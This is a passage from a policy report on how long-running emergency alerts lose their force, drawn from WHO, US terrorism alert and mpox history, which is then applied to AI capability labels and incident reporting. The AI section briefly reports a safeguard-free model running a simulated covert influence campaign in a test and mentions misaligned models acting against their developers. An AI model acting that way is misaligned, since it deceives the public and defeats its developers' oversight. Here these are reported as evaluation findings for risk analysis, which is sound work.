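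The evidence that repetition by itself makes people stop responding is weaker. In the 2016 tornado surveys, which tested this most directly, ten more warnings in a county were actually associated with 10% to 15% higher odds of acting, though the result was not statistically significant. But the average was about 12 or 13 warnings in five years, which may be too few to cause fatigue, so the result is weak evidence about alarms that sound every hour.

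There is almost no direct evidence on whether people stop responding to permanent warnings. A good test would leave a warning on in some places, end it in others where the danger was similar, and then compare how people in each group responded to a new warning. Governments could not easily run such a trial during a real emergency. The fading response to alerts in Ukraine is not direct evidence, because officials there issued repeated alerts instead of leaving one on.

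People cannot tell from a permanent warning when the danger changes, but nobody has shown that keeping one in place makes them care less about other warnings.

### From individuals to governments

These findings apply only partly to governments. A family under a tornado warning has minutes to decide and usually acts for itself, while a health ministry has days or weeks, specialist staff, and other governments to consult. The ministry can also read the evidence behind a declaration instead of relying on the alarm alone.

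Governments may nevertheless be more sensitive to false alarms than the public in some ways. The Weather Service has no regular way of telling people that a warning proved false, which may be one reason people underestimate how often warnings are false. By contrast, the H1N1 declaration led to public inquiries, and ministers had to explain unused vaccine. Governments also lose far more by closing schools unnecessarily than a household does by sheltering for half an hour.

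The experiments on busy people may be a better guide to how officials behave than the tornado surveys. The person who first reads a WHO statement often has to handle other work and many other alerts, much like the students in the 1993 experiment. If officials also respond to warnings about as often as past ones proved useful, they will sometimes ignore one that deserved attention. No study has tested this with health officials.

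Governments also watch each other. After the warnings in Carnation and Hawaii, many residents checked with neighbours or looked online before deciding what to do. In February 2020 many governments likewise waited to see what would happen. If a few influential governments ignore a declaration, others may conclude that it is safe to wait, even if they trust WHO. A survey of individual attitudes would not measure this effect.

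The biggest gap in the research is whether repeated warnings about one danger weaken people's response to warnings about another. The experiments and tornado studies mostly tested repeated warnings about the same hazard. WHO's problem is broader because it uses the same legal status for influenza, polio, Ebola and mpox. Jeannette Sutton, who studies disaster warnings at the University at Albany, worries that people annoyed by phone alerts about missing persons may turn alerts off and then miss a tornado warning. Governments cannot opt out of WHO's declarations in that way, but they can stop treating them as urgent.

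## Do graded levels, expiry dates or ending the emergency restore an alert's force?

Ending the emergency is the only one of the three remedies that clearly makes the alert informative again, but affected countries may then lose money and attention they still need. Graded levels can convey more information than an on-off alert, but in the best-known case officials kept the alert at a middle level for years. Expiry dates achieve little when the official who issued the alert can renew it alone.

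### Proposals for a lower level

People began to discuss graded WHO alerts during the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. In 2016 the committee that reviewed that outbreak for WHO complained that an on-off alert could force the world from relative inaction into an emergency with little warning. It proposed an "International Public Health Alert" for events that fell short of a PHEIC but still needed coordinated action. WHO could have introduced this alert without amending the IHR but never did.

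The committee listed factors for WHO to consider before issuing the new alert, including how far the disease had spread, whether it was new, and how much political and media interest it had drawn. Political and media interest is a strange criterion, because an early alert is most useful before politicians and journalists notice the danger.

COVID-19 revived the idea of an intermediate alert level. According to Devex's *Could a mid-alert system work for health emergencies?* (2021), a second review committee thought that such a level could let countries match their preparations to the risk, and that countries might report outbreaks more openly if they did not fear the travel restrictions that a PHEIC can bring. But the committee doubted that another level would make governments follow WHO's advice. It recommended that WHO publish its risk assessments more assertively, perhaps in a "World Alert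 and Response Notice" with instructions for countries.

A third committee, which reported to WHO in 2023, found "limited or mixed evidence" that intermediate alerts improve governments' response. It also pointed out that WHO already shares its assessments with governments on a secure website, and that governments get a warning whenever the Director-General announces an Emergency Committee meeting.

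Governments still considered adding a lower level. In April 2024 negotiators were discussing a "public health alert/PHEIC/pandemic continuum", according to WHO (2024). Devex's *Will new global health rules help make the world safer* reported that their draft had an "early action alert" below the PHEIC and a "pandemic emergency" above it. The drug industry's international federation called both terms too vague, according to Health Policy Watch's *Praise and criticism as talks to amend international health rules near conclusion*. Of the two new levels, member states kept only the upper one. NUS Centre for International Law (2024) described the final amendments as more toned down than the April draft.

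### The case against more levels

*Problematic Traffic Light Approaches to Public Health Emergencies of International Concern (PHEICs)*, by Wenham, Kavanagh and colleagues, sets out the main objections to graded levels. WHO would need indicators to separate the levels, but good data are scarce early in an outbreak. Governments that now press WHO not to declare a PHEIC would press even harder against a move from amber to red. Many outbreaks would therefore stay at amber, and people would come to see them as stable. Wenham and colleagues also think more levels would not address the main problem, which is that governments do not act on WHO's advice.

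The objection about data applies mainly to levels with fixed numerical thresholds. The Director-General already declares PHEICs on thin evidence without such thresholds, and could judge a lower level the same way. The objection about pressure is harder to answer, because governments would have a reason to resist every move to a higher level.

The only work the 2023 committee cited for its "limited or mixed evidence" was the version of this commentary published in *The Lancet*, so the committee does not add independent support.

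In principle, an extra level adds information. In the earlier example, where a severe event occurs in 2% of months, officials could use red when the evidence meets the stricter threshold, amber when it meets only the original one, and green otherwise.

| Level | Months at this level, out of 1,000 | Chance of an event |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 22 | 55% |
| Amber | 94 | 7% |
| Green | 884 | 0.2% |
| Amber, if officials never use green | 978 | 0.8% |

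If a single alert had covered all 116 red and amber months, people could only have put the chance at 16% in each of them. With two levels, they can save expensive precautions for red. But if officials never return to green, amber covers almost every month and indicates a risk below the 2% average. Whether more levels help therefore depends on whether officials are willing to lower the alert level.

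### The US colour code

In March 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States introduced a graded alert with five colours for the risk of terrorism: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). Officials raised the nationwide level from yellow to orange five times by the end of 2003, and later lowered it again each time. After that they mostly changed the level for particular places or industries. Air travel, for example, stayed at orange from August 2006.

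According to Wenham and colleagues, the scale spent its last five years at yellow and never reached green. It never reached blue nationwide either, so most people in effect saw only two of the five levels at first, and later only one.

The Department of Homeland Security abandoned the colours in 2011 after concluding that the alerts were too broad, gave people nothing to act on, and included too little information for particular regions and industries. Wenham and colleagues add that the public became cynical about the colours, but their only reference is the 2002 directive that created the system, which can't show how people reacted later.

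The colour code supports their prediction that alerts get stuck in the middle, but the number of levels may not be the cause. Officials had reason to fear blame for lowering the level, and WHO has the same reason to fear blame for ending the polio emergency, which is an on-off alert. The threat of terrorism also never quite goes away, so officials could always find a reason to stay at yellow.

### Other graded scales

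Wenham and colleagues describe two more graded scales. Aid agencies use a five-phase scale for food shortages. In Venezuela nobody activated it because the data were missing. In Somalia in 2011, the lower phases made the emergency seem normal, and serious action began only when the agencies declared a famine, the highest phase. The UN has a three-level scale for humanitarian emergencies, but only the top level has brought a faster response.

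Both cases suggest that a top level can keep its force while the levels below it lose theirs. That is a benefit, but the lower levels then fail at their main purpose, prompting early action. The evidence is weak because Wenham and colleagues do not compare these scales with on-off alerts. Donors who ignored the lower phases in Somalia might have ignored an on-off alert too.

Adding alert levels can also create new misunderstandings unless people know what each one measures. In 2009, many people mistook the highest of WHO's six pandemic phases for a measure of severity.

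### A level above the PHEIC

Since September 2025 the PHEIC has been the lower of two alert levels, below the pandemic emergency. The new level could give WHO a stronger alarm, since people reacted to the word "pandemic" in March 2020 after many governments had done little about the PHEIC. But it could also make a PHEIC seem less serious. When Tedros declared the current Ebola emergency, WHO announced in one sentence that the outbreak was a PHEIC and that it did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency. The second part could easily reassure a health ministry far from Congo.

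The alert level in the Ebola emergency has also stayed the same while the epidemic grew. It was a PHEIC when Congo had fewer than ten confirmed cases, and still a PHEIC six months later, when 68 health zones across eight provinces had reported cases, according to WHO. This may be the correct level, but anyone who followed only the level would have missed that growth.

WHO has not used the new level, so it is too early to judge it. If Wenham and colleagues are right, governments will now put most of their pressure on the step from PHEIC to pandemic emergency.

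### Alerts that expire

In April 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced its colour-coded threat levels with two kinds of alert. An "elevated" alert would warn of a credible threat, and an "imminent" alert would warn of a credible, specific and impending one. Each would lapse on a stated date unless the department extended it. The department would also describe the threat and tell people what to do, which addressed the complaint that the colours had been too vague.

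The new system had the opposite problem. The department issued no alerts of either kind for more than four years because few threats were specific enough. In December 2015 it added the bulletin, in effect a lower level, to cover general trends in terrorism. Bulletins soon became routine, with only one short gap between them from January 2021 to November 2023.

But these renewals were more informative than leaving the scale at yellow. Officials had to write a new account of the threat for each bulletin. In January 2021, soon after the attack on the US Capitol, they warned of domestic extremists angry about the change of president. In June 2025 they warned about the conflict with Iran. Even after years with a bulletin in force, a reader could learn from the text what had changed.

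The end of the series was less informative. The last bulletin expired in November 2023, and the department did not replace it until June 2025. Weeks before the expiry, the FBI director had told the Senate that Hamas's attack on Israel had increased the threat of terrorism in the United States, so people could not safely treat the absence of a bulletin as an all-clear.

### Emergencies that presidents renew

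US national emergencies are a longer test of expiry dates. Before 1976 they had no time limit, and in the early 1970s a Senate committee found four still in force, the oldest from the banking crisis of 1933. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it and informs Congress in the 90 days before the anniversary.

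Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran on 14 November 1979, ten days after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran. Iran released the last hostages in January 1981, but presidents of both parties have renewed the emergency for more than 45 years. It is the oldest of more than 40 national emergencies now in force.

Most of these emergencies are the legal basis for economic sanctions. If a president let one lapse, the government could lose the power to block payments or freeze assets, so presidents have a strong reason to renew it even if nothing has changed. As with Israel's permanent state of emergency, the renewals preserve legal powers, but people can learn very little from them about the current danger.

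Expiry can work when officials no longer need the powers. In October 2009 Barack Obama declared a national emergency over H1N1, which let the government relax some rules for hospitals. It lapsed a year later because he did not renew it. He did not have to announce that the danger was over, so he ran less risk of blame if the virus returned. WHO's system lacks this advantage because an emergency continues until the Director-General decides to end it.

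The 1976 law also requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency. Congress ignored this duty for decades and first voted on ending an emergency in 2019, after Donald Trump's declaration of an emergency at the Mexican border. Both chambers voted to end it, but Trump vetoed the resolution and Congress lacked the two-thirds majorities to override him. The law originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's agreement, but Congress changed it in 1985 after a Supreme Court ruling against similar powers.

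In April 2023 Joe Biden signed Congress's resolution ending the national emergency over COVID-19, about a month before he had planned to end it himself. This suggests that a review by someone other than the official in charge can end an emergency sooner, though Congress succeeded here only because Biden chose not to veto the resolution.

An expiry date therefore seems to work best when few other rules depend on the alert, or when someone else must agree to a renewal. Letting the alert lapse also has to make a difference. The apparent gaps in WHO's polio recommendations had no visible effect on what governments did.

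### Ending COVID-19 and mpox

WHO ended the COVID-19 emergency on 5 May 2023 and the mpox emergency on 11 May. *Public health round-up* reports that the Emergency Committee for COVID-19 had pointed to falling deaths, fewer hospital and intensive care admissions, and high levels of immunity, and had advised a move to long-term management. That August, Tedros issued standing recommendations for both diseases. The review committee had noted earlier that year that WHO had considered standing recommendations for polio and COVID-19 but had not yet used them.

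Neither disease had disappeared. *How epidemics end* (Charters and Heitman, 2021) shows that declaring an epidemic over while the disease persists is a very old practice. In the 17th century John Graunt, who studied London's death records, held that a plague epidemic was over when plague deaths returned to their normal rate, even if that rate was above zero. Cholera still killed 11 people in London in the week Queen Victoria declared a day of thanksgiving for its decline.

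WHO has not declared another COVID-19 emergency since ending the first. If it did so now, governments would learn that something important had changed, which another polio renewal cannot show them. Ending an alert therefore makes a new one informative again, even if people trust WHO no more than before.

WHO ended the first mpox emergency because cases had fallen, but the decline was mainly in Europe and North America, where one type of the virus, clade IIb, had been spreading. In Central Africa the more dangerous clade I was not under control. Later in 2023 scientists identified a new form, clade Ib, in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It spread efficiently between people through sex and other close contact.

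This history comes from *Sustaining Mpox Surveillance, Research, and Care Integration in a Post-PHEIC, Resource-Constrained World* (Katoto and Byamungu, 2026), which reports 80,276 suspected cases and 1,340 deaths in Africa in 2024, with more than five times as many cases as in the equivalent period of 2023. WHO's standing recommendations were in force while the virus spread but were not enough to contain it. Tedros declared the second emergency on 14 August 2024, fifteen months after ending the first.

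Governments still responded to the second declaration. *Dealing with mpox in southeast Asia* (2024), an editorial in a regional edition of *The Lancet*, describes tighter screening at ports and airports, about 32 Indian laboratories assigned to test for mpox, and a new hotline in Bangladesh. The wider response in Africa raised more than $1 billion and delivered over five million vaccine doses to 16 countries.

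This counts against the idea that a second emergency for the same disease will necessarily fail to get attention, but the attention may have had other causes. Clade I was thought to kill about 10% of patients, compared with 1–3% for clade II, so governments had good reason to take it more seriously. The response in Africa may also owe a lot to the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), which had declared a continental emergency one day before WHO acted.

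### A continental alert

Africa CDC's emergency declaration is similar to the regional level that some governments wanted to add to the IHR. *From PHEIC to PHECs* (Evaborhene, 2026) reports that after the declaration, the African Union released $10.4 million and Africa CDC agreed with a European agency and a manufacturer on a supply of 200,000 vaccine doses. Evaborhene thinks it is unclear whether the declaration influenced WHO.

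Wenham and colleagues had objected that regional alerts might make countries elsewhere feel safe, although those countries provide much of the money and supplies for a response. The events of August 2024 can't test this, because the continental alert was in force alone for only a day.

WHO ended its second mpox emergency on 5 September 2025, but Africa CDC kept its own until 22 January 2026. For more than four months, people could see from the two decisions that mpox was still an emergency in Africa but no longer an international one. Separate alerts may therefore avoid some of the pressure of a single scale, since one body can lower its alert without the other having to follow.

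### The "post-PHEIC paradox"

Katoto and Byamungu argue that the end of an international emergency can coincide with a worse burden in the countries where the disease persists, which they call the "post-PHEIC paradox". The virus continues to spread after WHO ends an emergency, they say, but special purchasing arrangements close, funding for extra laboratory work stops, emergency staff leave, vaccine donations fall and countries report fewer data.

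Poor surveillance can also make an emergency look ready to end. If laboratories do half as many tests while the number of infections stays the same, they will confirm roughly half as many cases, and officials may mistake the drop for success.

There is some evidence for this in Africa. Between early and late 2025, suspected mpox cases fell by 40% and confirmed cases by 60%. Laboratories were confirming about a third fewer cases for each suspected one, as one would expect if testing had become scarcer. WHO warned that reduced surveillance might lead countries to underestimate their cases. But the share of confirmed cases could also have fallen because fewer of the suspected patients had mpox. Katoto and Byamungu accept that the decline was real.

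Transmission continued after both emergencies ended. Clade Ib reached Madagascar in December 2025 and caused most of Africa's confirmed cases in the first half of 2026. This doesn't show that ending the emergencies increased transmission.

The loss of surveillance is also hard to blame on the end of the emergency, because it began earlier. The US Agency for International Development, which had paid for laboratories, community health workers and disease reporting across Africa, stopped providing foreign aid on 1 July 2025, two months before WHO ended the emergency. Surveillance was already shrinking during the decline in cases that WHO gave as its reason for ending the emergency. The ending may have made the loss worse.

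The effect of WHO ending the first emergency in 2023 is similarly unclear. Clade Ib spread afterwards, but African scientists' warnings got little international attention until the virus crossed borders. Keeping the emergency in place might have brought more testing to eastern Congo, or money might have kept going to the outbreak in richer countries. Researchers could test the paradox by tracking tests, staff and funding each month before and after an emergency ends, and by comparing countries that lost different amounts of US aid.

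Critics have similarly accused WHO of ending Ebola emergencies too soon and freeing donors to turn to other problems. According to Charters and Heitman, WHO replies that a PHEIC depends on the risk of wider spread or the need for international help, not on whether a disease still exists. This is a fair reading of the IHR. But if donors treat the status as a reason to pay, countries that still have the disease may lose funding when the risk to everyone else falls.

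The editorial on southeast Asia said it would be a "clear injustice" if mpox lost its emergency status once cases fell in rich countries. This is a strong argument for continued funding but a weaker one for keeping an international alert in force.

### The risk of ending too early

An announcement that a danger is over can also be wrong. In May 2015 WHO said Liberia was free of Ebola, but new cases appeared. It announced the end of transmission there in September, and the virus returned two months later. When WHO announced the end of the latest outbreak in January 2016, it warned that more flare-ups were likely. According to a news report, nobody was wearing the "Ebola free" T-shirts people had worn after earlier announcements.

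These announcements concerned the outbreak in one country, and the PHEIC stayed in force throughout. They suggest that officials can limit the damage from being wrong by claiming less. When WHO ended the West African emergency in March 2016, it said that the risk of international spread was low and that the countries could respond quickly to new cases. It did not claim that Ebola had gone, so a new case would not have proved it wrong.

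### Which remedy for which problem?

The remedies solve different problems, so choosing one depends on why an alert has lost its force.

| Problem | Most suitable remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Past alarms seemed false | A lower level for uncertain dangers | Governments may resist each step up, and officials may never lower the level |
| People have heard too many alerts | Ending alerts promptly, so that there are periods without one | Officials may have to declare the same emergency again |
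| An alert has been on for years | Ending it and moving the advice to a standing status | Affected countries may lose money and attention |
| Officials fear blame for ending it | Automatic expiry, with someone else's consent needed for renewal | The alert may lapse while the danger continues |

The first row relies mostly on theory. A warning that claims less should damage trust less if nothing happens, but none of the graded systems here provides a measurement of this. The second row has only slight support, from mpox, where governments responded after a fifteen-month break. The third has a stronger case because it follows from the information an alert can convey, whatever people think of the sender.

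Expiry dates and endings would both work better with a stated exit criterion. The 2016 review committee found that people did not generally understand the criteria for ending a PHEIC, and wanted WHO to publish a manual on the purpose, criteria and consequences of its alerts. Officials could then justify renewing an alert only by showing that the exit criterion had not yet been met, and an official who ended one could point to the criterion if the danger returned.

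The harm done by ending an emergency also depends on what governments do beforehand. Katoto and Byamungu note that many countries never moved their emergency spending on mpox into their regular budgets, so it was vulnerable when donors left. They recommend treating mpox through existing clinics for HIV and other sexually transmitted infections, which already have trained staff, laboratories and supplies. Separate arrangements would remain for pregnant women, children and severe cases. This should cost less than a separate mpox programme, but it would add work for clinics that are also losing donor funding. Katoto and Byamungu know of no published study of the costs in sub-Saharan Africa.

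## What does this record imply for AI alerts that could stay active for years?

A long-running AI alert would probably have the same problem as the polio emergency, because AI capabilities rarely disappear once developers have built them. Developers already put danger labels on their models, and those labels tend to stay. The record supports treating such labels as standing statuses and issuing a separate alert when the danger changes. Nobody seems to have tried this combination with AI, and it could miss a risk that grows slowly, because no single change may be big enough to set off an alert.

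### What exists in late 2026

The closest thing to a long-running AI alert is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer promises stricter safeguards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whose skills limit the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, explains both thresholds.

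Anthropic rated Mythos 5.1 above CB-1 but below CB-2. Three weeks later, it gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same rating in that model's *System Card* (22 September 2026). Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in the tests and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept the older model below CB-2. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

This rating is a standing status, since it describes a danger that persists. Anthropic had also given it to Claude Opus 5 in July. An earlier decision was closer to an alert, because readers learned from it that something had changed. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help with weapons, according to its *System card* (2025). Readers learn less each time Anthropic gives another model the same rating. OpenAI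 has a comparable scheme, and in July 2025 it began treating its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability.

Incident reports are more like alerts, because each is triggered by an event. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell an authority if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in 2027, gives them 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Anthropic has a single compliance framework for the California law and the EU's code of practice.

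Under all three laws, developers report to officials rather than to the public, and officials may then decide to warn people. The developers' duty is therefore more like a government's duty to notify WHO of a polio case than like WHO's power to declare an emergency.

The United States also has a voluntary arrangement. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to create a framework through which developers can give the government access to models before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). This access could help officials notice a danger early, but the framework does not create an alert either.

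| Arrangement | What it is | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' capability thresholds, such as CB-1 | Standing status | Anyone who reads the developer's reports |
| Incident reports in California, New York and the EU | Notifications of single events | Officials |
| US access to models before release | Voluntary sharing of information | US government |
| Declaration of an international AI emergency | Proposal | Governments and the public |
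| Ready-made treaties and crisis protocols | Proposal | Governments and international bodies |

### Proposals for an international AI emergency

No international body can declare an AI emergency the way WHO can declare a PHEIC. The proposal closest to WHO's model is in *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, which calls for an AI emergency playbook. It argues that governments can build one from existing rules, without complicated new institutions. Its examples are the IHR, which let WHO declare a health emergency and coordinate the response, and the treaties on nuclear accidents. Global Biz Outlook's *The World Is Not Ready for an AI Emergency* makes much the same case and also cites telecommunications failures and cybercrime. On this view, governments still have to agree on who would declare an AI emergency, who would inform the public, and how governments would stay in contact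 if normal channels failed.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) starts from the idea that a crisis could make governments cooperate if they had prepared for it. It recommends drafting "off-the-shelf" treaties in advance, with agreed red lines for unacceptable risks, and giving national AI safety and security institutes a formal role in a crisis. Governments could draft these texts now and settle enforcement and cost-sharing when they approve them. Chatham House also points out that some existing bodies could act without a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, and the UN's digital office could write protocols for incidents that cross borders.

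The second route looks easier at present. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation, according to the law firm Wiley's notice *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). While that remains US policy, an AI treaty with a strong power to declare emergencies would have little chance of American support.

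These proposals mostly concern incidents, which suit a declaration well because they start at a definite time. But if governments copied the IHR closely, their AI emergencies would also have no expiry date and no stated exit criterion. The polio emergency shows how long such an alert can last.

A declaration suits steady growth in AI capability much less well. A PHEIC is for situations that are "serious, sudden, unusual, or unexpected", as quoted in Surf Wiki's *Public health emergency of international concern*. The release of another stronger model is serious, but people expect it. Climate change raises the same difficulty. In May 2026 a commission convened by WHO's Europe office called on WHO to declare it a PHEIC, according to Arete News' *WHO-backed commission urges climate emergency declaration* (2026). If WHO did so, it would have another emergency with no foreseeable end.

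### How AI labels stop discriminating

Anthropic's biological rating has stayed the same even though its view of the risk has changed. It placed both Claude Mythos 5 and the later Mythos 5.1 above CB-1 and below CB-2. But in the Mythos 5 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic called that model's rating a "much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A regulator who read only the rating would have missed both points.

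The threshold had also changed. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected to a change in how Anthropic described CB-2 in that model's May 2026 card. By his account, CB-2 had covered any model that could significantly help people develop novel weapons, but now covered only models that could substitute for world-leading specialists. He considered the new threshold strictly harder to meet, and complained that Anthropic's card called the change a clarification while its policy called it a revision. Mythos 5 might have met the threshold under the older wording, given what Anthropic said about the help it could offer attackers.

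Anthropic may have had a good reason for the change, if a lack of rare expertise stops most people from developing new weapons. It was also more open than WHO in 2009, which altered its website's description of a pandemic without noting the change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. Still, anyone tracking the ratings over time needs to know that "below CB-2" did not mean the same thing in September as it had at the start of the year.

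A label can also lose its meaning when people apply it too broadly. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new term covers everything that met the existing legal definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system, even a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. The order keeps that definition for now but asks officials to propose a new one, according to Wiley.

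In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical AI that exceeds human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). News that a company had built such a system would be alarming. But the federal label doesn't show how dangerous a system is, because agencies are supposed to use it for harmless and dangerous systems alike.

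The order is not an alert, and the White House meant the new name as praise. The problem would come later, if a federal agency wanted to warn of superintelligence in the older sense and had to find another word. So far the change is incomplete. California's governor has told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". The State Department's page on its programme for AI supply chains uses both terms, and half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement still include "AI". Representative Ted Lieu says Congress will use the new term only for models at or near the original standard, which would preserve some of the term's meaning.

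Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in the Senate on 2 December. His speech changed no law, because only the president can formally declare a national emergency (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). His bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence has not moved since September. Even a formal declaration might not have stood out, because the United States already has more than 40 national emergencies in force. The speech could still have a political effect, since Democrats will control both chambers from January and Sanders plans to bring the bill back.

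Sanders expected some people to call him an alarmist and said he would "rather be safe than sorry", according to Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). This reasoning, which also underlies the design of smoke detectors, can justify starting an alert on weak evidence. But it doesn't help decide when to stop one, because continuing will nearly always look safer.

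### How far AI resembles polio and influenza

The H1N1 pandemic ended, and wild polio cases had fallen close to zero by 2021 before they rose again. AI capabilities do not decline in this way. If a model can help someone make a known weapon this year, it can still do so next year, and developers will probably have released stronger models by then. An alert that depended only on capability might never end, which makes AI a more extreme case than polio. A permanent label would, however, be more accurate for AI than it was for polio in 2021.

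The danger also depends on who can use a model and what its safeguards block, and these can change quickly in either direction. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% in August 2026 because they were stopping too many harmless requests. It continued to block work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. CB-1 describes capability, so a change like this can alter the risk without affecting the rating. An alert about a failed safeguard or a stolen model could end once someone had dealt with the problem, so the comparison with polio is weaker for such alerts.

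Critics of the polio emergency can compare it with case counts. AI has no agreed equivalent, so developers rely on tests of what their models can do, and a test can stop being useful as models improve. In one of Anthropic's tests, a safeguard-free version of Mythos 5.1 planned and ran a simulated covert influence campaign, scoring in the range for a higher tier of risk. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and the targets were simulated people. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, highlights how much Anthropic's decision on CB-2 depended on labor-intensive tests. Outsiders would find such tests hard to repeat.

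The lack of a count makes AI more like H1N1 than polio. In 2009 WHO had no consistent measure of severity, so its critics and defenders could choose the evidence that suited them. The same could easily happen after an AI alert.

It may also be impossible to tell whether an AI alert was right. Researchers could estimate the deaths from H1N1 afterwards because the virus spread despite the warnings. If Anthropic's safeguards stop someone from making a weapon, outsiders may be unable to tell that anyone tried. Good AI warnings are therefore especially likely to look like false alarms, which makes the research on the cry-wolf effect more relevant. Officials can also defend a bad warning by claiming that it prevented harm. Investigators could count blocked attempts, model thefts and reported incidents if companies and governments released the figures.

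Many of the people who receive AI warnings are specialists, such as regulators, security teams and researchers at other companies. They can read a 200-page system card and notice a change in the wording of a threshold, as Mowshowitz did, so studies of households under tornado warnings are a poor guide to their behaviour. But specialists are busy too, and busy students ignored many of the alarms in Bliss's experiment.

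The general public and many legislators will mostly hear the labels. In a Politico poll that Giella cites, about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. People who already expect danger may respond little to another general warning, which is probably why people in Hong Kong barely changed their precautions after WHO announced a pandemic in 2020.

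Anthropic sells the models it rates, which has no parallel in WHO's record. Declaring that a model had crossed CB-2 could mean expensive safeguards or a smaller market, so the company has a reason to set a high threshold. It might also gain from a reputation for building powerful models, which would be a reason to set a lower one. Critics of WHO's H1N1 response suspected its advisers of having a financial interest in raising the alarm, but they had to look for that interest. A developer's interest in its own ratings is obvious from the start, so people may discount the ratings even if they have all been accurate.

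### A five-year example

An example with invented numbers shows the difference between one permanent alert and a status with separate alerts. Suppose a government faces dangerous AI capabilities for five years, or 60 months. In 54 of those months, the chance of a severe incident is 1% each month. In the other six it is 10%, perhaps because thieves have copied a model or users have found a way around its safeguards. The expected number of severe incidents over the five years is 1.14 (54 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.10).

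Under the first system, officials set a single red level at the start and leave it on. From this, the government can tell only that the risk averages 1.9% a month.

Under the second system, a standing status covers all 60 months, and officials issue an alert for any month when they think the danger has jumped. They catch five of the six dangerous months and raise four false alarms. The average risk is 6% in the nine months with an alert (5 × 10% + 4 × 1%, divided by 9), compared with about 1.2% in the other 51.

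To see what this information is worth, suppose a severe incident does 100 units of harm. An emergency precaution, such as cutting off public access to the most capable models, would prevent it but do 3 units of harm each month. The precaution is worth taking in any month when the risk of an incident is above 3%.

| | Red level left on | Standing status plus alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Months with an alert | 60 | 9 |
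| Risk in a month with an alert | 1.9% | 6% |
| Risk in a month without one | No such months | 1.2% |
| Best use of the precaution | Never | In the 9 months with an alert |
| Cost of precautions | 0 | 27 |
| Expected harm from incidents | 114 | 60 |
| Total | 114 | 87 |

With the red level, the government's best choice is to do nothing, because taking the precaution every month would cost 180 units. With separate alerts it saves 27 units, even though four of the nine alerts are false. The standing status is also useful as an instruction to agencies to keep up routine protection in all 60 months, so the end of an alert need not suggest that the danger is over. That suggestion was the polio committee's main worry about ending its emergency.

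The gain depends on whether officials can recognise a dangerous month. If they issued nine alerts in randomly chosen months, the risk in those months would be the same 1.9% as in any other, and the government would have a more complicated system but no better information about when the risk is high.

Slow growth is a harder problem. In this version of the example, there are no sudden jumps, and the monthly risk grows by one percentage point a year, from 1% in the first year to 5% in the fifth. Officials who issue an alert only when the risk rises by at least five points from one month to the next will never issue one, even though an ordinary month in the fifth year is almost as dangerous as an alert month in the first version. In the last two years, taking the precaution every month would cost 72 units and prevent 108 units of harm. A government that waited for an alert would lose the 36-unit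 difference, which is more than it saved by waiting in the first version.

The red level would not show this growth either. Officials could detect it by comparing the current risk with the risk when they set the status or last issued an alert, rather than with last month's risk. If they issued an alert each time the risk doubled, the first would come at the start of the second year and the next at the start of the fourth, just as the precaution became worthwhile.

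This solution is hard to apply because nobody can measure AI risk well enough to tell 2% from 4%. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The change is a useful sign, and under the doubling rule it might have called for an alert. But readers cannot tell from the two phrases whether the risk is twice or ten times as high.

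WHO has already used something like the second system for mpox, since standing recommendations were in force when it declared the second mpox emergency. Governments responded to the new alert, but by then the virus had been spreading in eastern Congo for months. The standing recommendations had not led anyone to watch closely enough to notice the change early.

### Design rules for AI alerts

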